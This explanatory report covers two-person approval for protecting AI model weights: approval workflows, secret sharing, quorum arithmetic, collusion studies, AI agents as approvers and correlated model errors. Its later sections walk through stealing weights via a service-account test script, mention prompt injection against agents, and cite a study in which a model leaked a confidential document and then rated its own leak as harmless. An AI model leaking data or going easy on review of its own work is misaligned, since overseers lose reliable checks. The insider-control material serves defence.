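Software can require a second person's approval without anyone having to go to a locked room. Suppose Nadia, an engineer, needs to copy a model's weights to a server in another data centre.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nadia asks the approval system to make the copy. She has no permission to make it herself. | She copies the file directly and never asks. |
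| Reason | She explains why the other data centre needs the weights. | The approver cannot distinguish necessary work from theft. |
| Independent approver | The system chooses a qualified person who does not report to her. | She approves her own request from a second account, or always chooses a friend. |
| Exact action | The approval covers one version of the file and one destination. | She obtains approval for a harmless copy and then changes the destination. |
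| Short expiry | The approval allows one copy within the next hour. | An intruder who takes over her account uses an old approval months later. |
| Enforcement | A system that neither person administers checks the approval and makes the copy. | One of them edits the approver group or switches off the check. |
| Log | The system records the request, the decision and the result where neither person can alter them. | Nobody notices that one approver agrees to everything within seconds. |

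Requiring approval to copy the weights achieves little if Nadia can get them another way, such as by restoring a backup on her own. The approval system, not individual staff, should therefore have the permission to copy them.

Choosing approvers at random makes it harder for a requester to rely on a friend. If one of ten possible approvers is Nadia's accomplice, the system will pick that person for about 10% of her requests. But if she can cancel a request and try again, ten attempts give her a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of getting the accomplice at least once. The system should keep the same approver when somebody resubmits a request, and alert a reviewer to repeated cancellations.

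The system can use a hash to tie the approval to an exact action, as the root-zone ceremonies do. A file name is not enough, because Nadia could change the file's contents after the approval without changing its name. The system should calculate the file's hash when she makes the request and again just before copying, and refuse to copy it if the two differ. It also needs to verify the receiving machine's identity, since an administrator may be able to redirect a server's name to another computer.

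The administrator of the approver group can be more dangerous than the requester, because he could add a second account of his own to the group and approve anything. He could also reset an approver's password and log in as that person. Changes to the group, the required number of approvals and the approval software should therefore need approval too, preferably from the existing approvers.

### Approval services from cloud companies

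Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offers a ready-made version called Multi-party approval. When somebody attempts a protected operation, such as opening an isolated store of backups, the service suspends the operation and emails the approvers, according to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*. The operation runs only after enough of them agree.

Each team must have at least three approvers, and each operation needs at least two approvals. AWS recommends requiring fewer approvals than there are approvers, so that one absence does not block the work. A team can have up to 20 members, according to AWS's support site. If a team of 20 requires two approvals, any of 190 pairs could approve a theft, although the other 18 members would also receive the email.

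The service ties approval to a particular target, so a request to open a backup vault includes the vault's full identifier. The company also shares its approval team only with chosen accounts, which AWS says prevents arbitrary accounts from sending requests to the team. The team's administrator sets the approvers and threshold at the start. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* says that once the team is active, the administrator "can request" changes to them.

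Approvers in such a system log in through a service that the company's own administrators manage, so an administrator could reset an approver's credentials and vote in his name. To prevent this, AWS began emailing each approver a six-digit code in February 2026, which he must enter within ten minutes (AWS, 2026). An administrator who can also read the approver's email could presumably still obtain the code, so different staff should manage logins and email.

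The following month, AWS added test approvals, which let a customer check in advance whether its approvers still respond (*Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). AWS considers an approver inactive if they have not responded in two or more sessions or their account no longer works.

AWS decides which operations the service can protect. A company that wants two people to approve something else, such as reading a specific file, may have to build its own system. Other cloud companies have begun to offer similar services. Snowflake, which sells cloud databases, made its version generally available on 4 August 2026. Kawabata (2026) tested it on a change to the network policy, which controls which addresses can connect to a database. The test also covered rejecting and cancelling requests.

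### Splitting a key between people

Approval software protects a file only while nobody can bypass it. A company can also encrypt the file and divide the decryption key between several people. "Split knowledge" means that no person's part reveals anything about the whole key. Cutting a key in half does not achieve this, because someone with half of a 128-bit key has only 2⁶⁴ possibilities left to try, instead of 2¹²⁸.

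In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, threshold secret sharing. Any *k* of *n* people can rebuild the key, while *k* − 1 people learn nothing about it. For *k* = 2, the method works because two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

Suppose the key is 5, and any two of Ana, Ben and Carla should be able to rebuild it. The calculation uses remainders after division by 11, a prime number larger than the key. The computer that creates the shares picks a random slope, here 8, and calculates

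*f*(*x*) = 5 + 8*x* (mod 11)

The key is the value at *x* = 0, which nobody receives.

| Person | *x* | 5 + 8*x* | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 13 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 21 | 10 |
| Carla | 3 | 29 | 7 |

If Ana and Ben combine their shares, they see that the line rises from 2 to 10 in one step, so its slope is 8. One step back from Ana's point, the line is at 2 − 8 = −6. Adding 11 gives the key, 5.

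Ana and Carla see a rise of 5 over two steps, so they need a slope that leaves a remainder of 5 when doubled and divided by 11. A slope of 8 works because 2 × 8 = 16 = 11 + 5. They then find the key in the same way.

From her share alone, Ana knows only that the key plus the slope leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. If the key were 0, the slope would be 2, and if the key were 1, the slope would be 1. Each possible key from 0 to 10 matches exactly one slope, so her share does not make any key more likely than another.

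For larger thresholds, a curve with more random coefficients replaces the line:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹ (mod *p*)

Here *s* is the key and *p* is a prime larger than any possible key. Real keys are so large that nobody could try every possible value.

ICANN uses secret sharing for the root zone's backups. A storage key encrypts the backups, and seven outsiders each hold one share of that key, usually in a bank deposit box. Any five can rebuild the storage key, but they would still need an encrypted backup, which is in a safe at one of the sites.

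The basic method does not detect a false share. If Ana supplied 3 instead of 2, she and Ben would calculate the key as 7 and discover the mistake only when it failed to open the file. The shares also don't record what their holders agreed to, but an approval system can. Once two people have rebuilt the key, whoever controls the computer can keep the key and decrypt the file again later. Rebuilding it inside a hardware security module reduces this risk.

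Splitting a key does not protect weights that a server has already decrypted. A computer normally has to hold the weights in memory in usable form to run the model, so someone with enough control over that computer can copy them without any share of the key. Secret sharing therefore suits backups and files in transit better than a model that serves customers all day.

### Choosing the quorum

A quorum is the number of people who must agree. Requiring more of them makes collusion harder but increases the chance that too few will be available. If each of *n* people is available with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* are available is

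Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. If three people are each available 80% of the time, the chance that at least two are available is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896, or about 90%.

| Quorum | Chance that enough are available | Approvers who must collude | Possible groups of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
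| 2 of 2 | 64% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 90% | 2 | 3 |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 2 | 10 |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 3 | 10 |
| 3 of 7 | 99.5% | 3 | 35 |
| 5 of 7 | 85% | 5 | 21 |

Adding approvers without raising the threshold makes the work easier to finish but gives a thief more people to recruit. Suppose each approver independently has a 1% chance of being willing to help the thief. The chance that a team contains enough willing people is about 1 in 3,400 if two of three must approve, 1 in 1,000 for two of five and 1 in 100,000 for three of five. Three of five therefore makes the work easier to finish than two of three and is also harder for a thief to defeat, although each request interrupts one more person. The same reasoning applies to an intruder who steals approvers' accounts.

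The effect of a two-of-three rule depends on whether the requester is also an approver. If Nadia is not an approver, she needs two accomplices. If she is an approver and can vote on her own request, she needs only one. Forbidding her to vote on it means she needs two again, but then both of her colleagues must be available, which has a 64% chance, so a team whose members often make requests needs a fourth person.

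The weakest assumption in these calculations is that approvers are independent of one another. By the formula, the root zone's three-of-seven rule should almost never lack a quorum, but the pandemic kept most of the officers at home at once. A public holiday or a login system failure can also make a whole team unavailable. Collusion is not independent either, because a manager may be able to pressure several approvers who report to him. Choosing approvers from different departments and countries reduces both problems. This is easier in software than in the root-zone ceremonies, because approvers can vote remotely.

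Different actions on the same asset can have different quorums. Routine signing of the root zone requires three of seven officers, but recovering the storage key requires five of seven share holders. Recovery is rare, so a delay may be acceptable. The higher threshold also makes permanent loss more likely. If three of the seven shares are lost, the remaining four holders cannot rebuild the key, so ICANN requires every holder to prove once a year that they still have their share.

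## How well separation and second checks work

Segregation of duties assumes that a thief will have trouble finding an accomplice. Two-person approval also assumes that the second person will notice what the first got wrong. Researchers have studied these assumptions in fraud cases, in laboratory games about bribery and lying, and on hospital wards. Their results suggest that a second person helps much less than simple arithmetic predicts, unless that person is independent of the first.

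### What fraud investigators report

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), has the most detailed recent figures on theft by employees. ACFE asked its certified investigators to describe the largest case each had completed between January 2024 and September 2025, and received 2,402 usable answers covering 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted a year before anyone detected it.

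Investigators named the main weakness that contributed to each fraud. They cited a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases and an override of existing controls in another 19%. Overrides were about equally common in frauds by ordinary employees, managers and owners. Only 4% of investigators blamed a lack of independent checks or audits, but the categories overlap. A company that lets one person enter and approve invoices lacks both an internal control and an independent check, and the investigator had to choose one answer. The figures therefore don't show how many of these frauds separating duties would have stopped.

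Losses were much larger when several people took part.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can bypass controls together. That is plausible, but a large theft may also need more people, and senior staff may both be able to steal more and have more subordinates to recruit.

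A high share of collusion can be a sign that separation works, so the table doesn't show that half of all thieves easily find accomplices. Suppose that 80 employees would steal alone and 20 groups would steal together. If separation stops 60 of the lone thieves and none of the groups, collusion rises from 20% of the cases to 50%, even though the company has prevented most of the thefts.

Many of the accomplices worked outside the company; 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. Dividing duties among employees does little to stop a buyer from agreeing with a supplier to pay inflated prices, because each colleague who checks the invoice sees a genuine order from a real firm.

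### The frauds that never happened

ACFE also compared losses at organisations with and without each of 18 controls, but segregation of duties was not one of them. The closest were management review, in which managers check the accounts and transactions, and a policy of job rotation or mandatory holidays. When an employee has to take a holiday, somebody else does the work and may notice anything the employee was hiding.

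| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

ACFE describes the controls as "associated with" lower losses, and the data support no stronger claim. Every case in the sample is a fraud that somebody detected. If Barings had divided Leeson's job in 1992 and lost nothing, it would not qualify for such a sample. Because the survey leaves out organisations where a control prevented fraud altogether, it cannot show how much fraud the control prevented.

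Even the lower losses can be misleading, because the figures include only detected frauds. Suppose two companies each suffer three frauds of $10,000 and two of $200,000. One reviews its accounts closely and detects all five, so its median detected loss is $10,000. The other detects only the two large ones, so its median is $200,000. The review appears to have cut losses by 95%, but both companies lost $430,000.

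A better study would introduce separation at some branches of a company before others, in random order, and then audit all the branches equally thoroughly. It would have to count the total loss at every branch, including those with no fraud.

### Two officials and one bribe

Laboratory experiments can compare individuals with pairs under the same conditions. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested 192 people at the University of Munich in a game about bribery. A client could offer an official up to 12 points, which the experimenter tripled. The official could refuse the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or spend 4 points on a favour worth 16 to the client. The favour cost the public 24 points, deducted from other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

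In some versions, two officials had to decide together. Each first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. Any disagreement after that blocked the deal, so either official could veto it.

| Version | Corrupt deals completed |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% |
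| Two officials sharing the bribe and the cost | 42% |

If two officials like those in the first row had decided independently, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). Instead, adding a second official nearly doubled the rate of corruption.

The veto failed because reluctant officials gave way. When each official received the full bribe, the two initially disagreed on 32% of deals, and 73% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. When they shared the bribe, the figures were 39% and 53%. Of the 132 statements Schikora analysed from their messages, 12% mentioned the harm to others, while 56% discussed how to get more money from the client over time. When an official did mention the harm, the conversation usually then turned to profit.

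Pairs were not significantly more likely than individuals to accept a bribe, but they were more likely to do the favour in return, especially for large bribes. An official who took the money and did nothing counted as a failed deal. This makes part of the result less alarming, because some individuals who appeared honest had cheated the client.

Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found a similar pattern in China and Germany. Groups were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering and when receiving bribes, except that German women behaved less corruptly in groups. The dataset, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai.

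A second person may be more useful on the side paying a bribe than on the side receiving it. In a bribery game, a four-eyes rule for the briber made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the players met repeatedly.

### Pairs who lie together

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied a simpler kind of collusion. Player A rolls a die in private and reports the number. Player B sees the report, rolls another die in private and reports that number. If the two reported numbers match, each player receives that many euros, so a pair of sixes pays €6 each. If they differ, neither gets anything.

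Player B is in much the same position as an approver, because a truthful report would usually stop the payment. Honest pairs would match one time in six, or about 3.3 times in 20 rounds. The pairs in the experiment reported about five times as many matches, and some reported one in every round. According to *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, people who rolled both dice alone reported fewer matches than the pairs did.

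Weisel and Shalvi found less brazen lying in versions where one player received a fixed sum whether or not there was a match. It made almost no difference whether that player was A or B. So an approver with nothing to gain may reduce cheating even if the requester still has the same motive.

Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in *The collaborative roots of corruption?* and stressed the importance of context. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that their effect was in the same direction but smaller. The people in the pair also matter. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* sorted 118 pairs by how well each person had followed rules in an earlier task, and found that the better rule-followers cheated less.

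### From the laboratory to the office

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined data from 123 experimental treatments and 10,923 participants. People lied more when more money was at stake, when nobody outside the group suffered, when their partners lied, and in later rounds. People were less dishonest in field studies than in laboratories. In one field study, researchers gave pairs of restaurant diners too much change and recorded whether they returned it.

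These games probably overstate how much employees would collude. The experiments in the review did not punish lying. In the dice game, lying takes money only from the experimenter's budget, and neither player can betray the other. An employee who proposes a theft risks dismissal or prison if the colleague reports it. If the colleague agrees, the employee must trust them with the proceeds.

Other differences could make collusion more likely at work. Schikora's participants were anonymous and earned about €14 on average, whereas colleagues may be friends and model weights may be worth a great deal of money to a competitor. The experiments give good reason to doubt that two people who share a reward will restrain each other, but we can't use their percentages to estimate how many approvers would accept a bribe.

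*The truth about lies* (2019), a review of dishonesty experiments, found substantial evidence of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that even the simple coin-flipping studies in that review were too different to combine. Leib and colleagues pooled 21 tasks that vary even more, so their comparisons between kinds of study deserve more caution than the result of a single well-run experiment.

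### Double-checking medicines

Most people who approve a bad request do so by mistake, not because they are corrupt. Hospitals have long used a second person to catch mistakes. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it.

In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second something that could influence the result, such as "this is 5 milligrams, isn't it?" The second nurse may then try to confirm that number instead of calculating the dose.

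Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether staff followed the policy. None of the 13 investigated whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three explained whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

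*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) is an observational study of 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses.

| What the nurses did when a double check was mandatory | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
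| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The researchers found no significant difference in errors between doses with and without the mandatory double check. The odds of an error were 11% lower with the check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. An audit of signatures would have shown that the nurses followed the policy more than 90% of the time. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

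Nurses also double-checked 416 doses for which the hospital did not require it, and the odds of an error in those doses were 29% lower. A nurse who asks for help because something looks odd may get a more careful check than one who just needs a signature. But nurses who ask for optional checks may also be more careful in general, which the study could not rule out. The study also included only 36 mandatory independent checks, too few to establish how well independent checks work.

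### The arithmetic of deference

Primed checks can achieve so little because the approvers' mistakes may not be independent. If two approvers each miss 10% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of those requests.

Now suppose that the second approver defers to the first half the time, agreeing without really looking. When the first misses a bad request, the second also lets it through in all of the cases where he defers and in 10% of the others. Together they miss

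0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%

If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of problems when they look properly, and the second defers to the first a share *d* of the time, the share that both miss is *m* × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *m*).

| How often the second approver defers | Bad requests that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Never | 10 |
| 10% of the time | 19 |
| 50% of the time | 55 |
| 90% of the time | 91 |
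| Always | 100 |

Two approvers can also miss the same bad requests without deferring to each other. Suppose one bad request in ten comes with a forgery that nobody can recognise, and everyone catches the other nine. Each approver misses 10% of bad requests, and the two together still miss 10%, however honestly and separately they work. Two people with the same training, or two AI reviewers built on the same model, may share blind spots like this. Giving the second approver a different source of information, such as a phone call to the supposed recipient, would help more than having them check the same document.

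### Can a second check make people careless?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. An extra guard may help thieves from the inside. Guards may also take less care because they expect others to notice problems, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who feel safer may take more risks, for example by storing more dangerous material at the site.

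The calculation above also shows that a modest loss of care can cancel the benefit of a second approver who often defers to the first. Suppose that one person working alone misses 10% of bad requests, but that people become less careful when they know somebody else will check. If the two approvers are otherwise independent, together they still miss fewer bad requests than the person working alone until each misses about 32%. If the second also defers half the time, the pair does no better than that person once each misses about 17%.

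Sagan's argument about insiders applies less to two-person approval than to extra guards. Each extra guard with his own key is another person who could steal alone, whereas an extra approver could copy a file only by colluding with someone else.

Shirking is also easier to detect in software than at a fence, because a company can send approvers fake requests and count how many they catch. Tests like this don't reveal overconfidence among managers, who might give 50 more engineers the right to request copies of the model weights because "two people have to approve it anyway". The new control may then increase the number of copies and leave the company no safer.

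### The chance of two malicious people

A two-person rule is most valuable when malicious employees are rare and don't know each other. Suppose that 200 people have sensitive access and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being malicious. The chance that at least one is malicious is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

To find the chance of at least two, subtract the chance of exactly one as well:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹ ≈ 1.7%

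Requiring two people cuts the risk by a factor of about ten, and by more if the two malicious people never discover each other or lack the right permissions. This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| People with access | Chance that each is malicious | At least one malicious | At least two malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 1% | 87% | 60% |

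Reducing access from 200 people to 20 makes a malicious pair about 90 times less likely. In the last row, a two-person rule offers little protection because the company probably employs at least two malicious people.

Recruitment breaks the assumption of independence, because one malicious person can persuade others to join them. Suppose a lone thief approaches up to three colleagues, each of whom has a 10% chance of agreeing. The chance of finding an accomplice is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Across the company of 200, this raises the chance of a malicious pair from 1.7% to about 6%.

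That calculation assumes that colleagues who refuse keep quiet. If half of them report the thief and the company then stops him, his chance of finding an accomplice falls from 27% to about 17%, even though each colleague is just as likely to agree as before. The chance that somebody reports him before he finds an accomplice is about 74%.

Coercion can remove the need for a second malicious person. If 20 of the 200 employees are managers who can each pressure a subordinate into approving anything, one malicious manager is enough. This roughly doubles the original 1.7% chance. An outside group that can threaten employees' families, or an intruder who can reset everyone's passwords, may obtain both approvals through a single attack. The chance of that doesn't depend on how many employees are malicious, and adding a third approver may barely reduce it.

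### Keeping the second person independent

The hospital study suggests that approvers should decide before they learn what others decided. If Nadia asks to copy model weights, the system can hide each approver's vote from the other until both have voted. At least one approver should confirm her reason with a source she does not control, such as the team that runs the receiving server.

A single refusal should also be enough to stop a request. Schikora's officials went back to the same partner after each disagreement, which gave the one who wanted the bribe another chance to persuade the other. An approval system can instead send any appeal to a new reviewer, who sees the refusal and the reason for it. Approvers also shouldn't lose anything by refusing. If Nadia's project has a deadline and the approver's bonus depends on meeting it, the two share a payoff, much like the players in the dice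 game.

Companies can make collusion riskier by rewarding people who report being asked to collude. Leib recommends forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing and responding to small deceits before they spread. Forgiveness matters most after an approver has agreed to one improper request, because the thief who made the request can otherwise use it to blackmail the approver.

A company can measure deference with harmless test requests, showing some to approvers alone and others with a note that a colleague has already approved. If approvers miss 10% of the bad requests without the note and 55% with it, they are deferring half the time when they see the note. The company can also check for shared blind spots by having two approvers separately judge the same 100 bad requests. If each misses ten, independent mistakes would overlap on about one request. An overlap of six or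 seven would mean that the second approver adds much less protection than the 1% calculation suggests.

Test requests measure whether approvers pay attention, but not whether they would refuse a bribe or resist a threat. None of the studies here measured the latter in a real company, or compared thefts of sensitive files before and after an organisation introduced two-person approval. The 0.1% chance that an employee is malicious is an assumption. Organisations could record how often approvers refuse requests, how often employees report improper approaches and how often investigations confirm them, but these records would miss undiscovered conspiracies.

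## Service accounts and AI agents

Automated jobs that back up files, test programs and install new versions overnight each run under a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person. Service accounts often have powerful permissions. A scan for conflicting permissions that covers only people's accounts misses these permissions and the people who can use them through a service account.

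### From a test script to the model weights

Suppose Ines, an engineer at an AI company, has no permission to read model weights. She maintains the script for a nightly job that tests the newest model. The job runs under a service account called eval-runner, which has to read the weights to load the model. Ines may also send test results to an outside partner. She could steal the weights in five steps.

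| Step | What happens | Whose permission allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines adds a line to the test script. | Hers, to edit test scripts |
| 2 | The deployment pipeline, the software that installs and starts programs automatically, runs the new script as eval-runner. | The pipeline's |
| 3 | The script reads the weights. | eval-runner's |
| 4 | The added line saves a copy among the test results. | eval-runner's |
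| 5 | Ines sends the "results" to an address outside the company. | Hers, to export test results |

A scan of employees' permissions would report no conflict, because Ines can export files but cannot read the weights. Including eval-runner in the scan as another employee would not change the result, because eval-runner cannot send anything outside. The access log would also look normal, because eval-runner reads the weights every night.

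### Counting control as possession

The remedy is to count anyone who controls an identity as holding all its permissions. An identity here is any account that a system recognises, whether a person or a program uses it. There are several ways to control one:

- editing the code it runs, or the settings that decide which code it runs
- "assuming" it, which in many cloud systems means temporarily taking on its permissions
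- reading its password or secret key
- administering the machine it runs on
- changing who may do any of these things

If D(*x*) is the set of permissions that *x* holds directly, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the identities that *x* can control without anyone's help, then the effective permissions of *x* are

E(*x*) = D(*x*) ∪ E(*y*₁) ∪ E(*y*₂) ∪ …

The scan has to repeat this calculation until it finds nothing new, because control can pass through several identities. For example, an engineer who cannot edit the test script may still be able to edit the program that installs it.

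If three people are allowed to read the weights directly and 40 other engineers can edit the script, 43 people can obtain the weights. If each employee has a 0.1% chance of being malicious, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one is malicious rises from 0.3% for the three to 4.2% for all 43.

Mandatory code review can break the path. If a colleague must approve every change to the script, Ines no longer controls eval-runner alone, and the scan should record that the path takes two people. But many pipelines run tests on a proposed change before anyone reviews it. If those tests also run as eval-runner, the weights could be copied out before the reviewer opens the change. A safer design gives the test job no access to the weights file. A separate service loads the model, and the job can only send it questions and receive answers.

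Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) applies a similarly broad test to employees who might steal weights. It classifies an insider as "sophisticated" if they have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". The nightly test job is such a system, even though it stores no weights.

### Agents that borrow a person's rights

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to decide what to do and then does it with little supervision, for instance by editing files or sending messages. The agent needs permissions, which a company can provide either by giving it its own account or by letting it use some of the rights of the person it works for.

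| | The agent has its own identity | The agent uses a person's rights |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | The same for everyone who gives it instructions | At most what that person can do |
| What the log shows | That the agent acted, but perhaps not who asked | That the person acted, but perhaps not that an agent did it |
| Main danger | Someone without a permission asks an agent that has it. | The agent can use every conflicting permission the person has. |
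| How to scan it | Count its permissions as held by everyone who can instruct or change it. | Count its actions as the person's own. |

Giving an agent its own identity works best when each request also carries the identity of the person behind it, and the system allows only actions that both are permitted to take. For example, if an agent can read weights and run tests, and a user can run tests and read results, then the agent may run tests for that user but may not read weights or results.

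This limits individual actions but doesn't remove a conflict the person already has. Suppose Leila may enter invoices and approve those that other people entered. If her agent enters an invoice, the system should treat Leila as having entered it and stop her and all her agents from approving it. Two agents that one person runs count as one party, even if they have different names, accounts and models.

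Official guidance on this is still at an early stage. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They want systems to distinguish agents from people and to link each agent to a specific user, so that somebody remains accountable. One candidate standard is OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited rights without sharing a password. A possible use case is a deployment pipeline that includes AI agents, which would raise the same problem as Ines's script.

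The draft leaves the hardest questions to its readers, including how to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" someone, how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to handle an agent that combines data from several sources into something its user may not be allowed to see. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" here means "AI"), offers a summary of the comments but still lists the project description as future work. NIST is separately adapting its catalogue of safeguards to AI, with one version for single agents and another for systems of several agents.

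Many of the difficulties are old, and NIST remarks in a post about the comments that identity management has had the same problems for decades. But an attacker can gain control of an agent in at least one way that does not work on a nightly script. An agent reads emails, web pages and code comments, and may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. This is known as prompt injection. If a scan counted everyone who can email the agent as holding its permissions, it would list too many people to be useful. It is more practical to keep dangerous permissions away from any agent that reads text from outsiders.

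Agents also make many more changes than people do. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed an imaginary AI company, based on public documents, whose coding agents can alter the company's software. They point out that code review judges each change separately, not their combined effect. On Monday an agent might add eval-runner to a group so that it can use a shared tool. On Thursday another agent might give that group access to the weights for a different reason. Each request would look sensible to its reviewer, but together they would give eval-runner access to the weights. A company can catch this by recalculating effective permissions before it accepts any change to accounts, groups or pipelines.

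### Whether an AI can be the second party

If a company lets an AI agent approve requests, whoever can edit the agent's instructions, replace its model or log in to its account can decide what it approves. The agent's approval is therefore no stronger a check than that person's own approval. If Ines controls the agent that reviews her request, she is approving her own request. If Omar controls it, the agent follows his general instructions, but he has not reviewed this particular request.

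Some proposals would let an agent be the approver. In comments to NIST, the identity software company SpruceID suggested that an agent needing more permissions should ask "a human approver or … another authorized agent". Approval by another agent adds a second party only if a different person controls that agent.

Separate control is not enough, however. As with two human approvers, the protection also depends on whether they miss different things.

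### Models that make the same mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

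Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors, *ρ*, was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts a panel of *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

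*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Kohli estimated that human panels were about twice as independent as the models. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, and Kohli notes that the correlation between their errors could differ for code review.

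Newer models are more accurate than older ones, but their errors are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

This correlation has the same effect as deference between human approvers, and the earlier formula for deference applies with *ρ* in place of *d*. Two models with a correlation of 0.56 protect a company about as well as two people of the same accuracy, one of whom agrees with the other without checking 56% of the time.

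A weaker model can be a better partner than a second strong one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The small models were right about 66% of the time. The table is based on the assumptions that reviewers miss bad requests as often as these models made errors, and that either reviewer can stop a request.

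| Reviewers | Correlation | Bad requests that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One strong model | – | 80 |
| Two strong models, if they were independent | 0 | 6 |
| Two strong models | 0.56 | 48 |
| One strong and one weak model | 0.07 | 36 |

The weak model's objections might also block about a third of the good requests. A majority vote would avoid that but lose much of the benefit of having different reviewers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of the models tested, but a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. One compromise is to have a person decide any request the models disagree about.

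### Models that review their own work

A model that both writes and reviews code may also be too lenient on its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed ten models an action either as a user's submission in a new conversation or as the model's own earlier contribution. The models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve an unsafe code change. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked the document earlier in the same conversation.

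The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and telling a model that it was the author had little effect. A company can therefore avoid much of the bias by starting the review in a new conversation, although the reviewer will still have the same blind spots as the author. The company should also test the reviewer on the model's own work, because a test on other people's code may make the reviewer look better than it is.

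AI products already review a great deal of their own code. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 proposed code changes on GitHub that AI products had both written and reviewed. The same product did both in 208,145 of them. The study counted only AI reviews, so people may have reviewed these changes too.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

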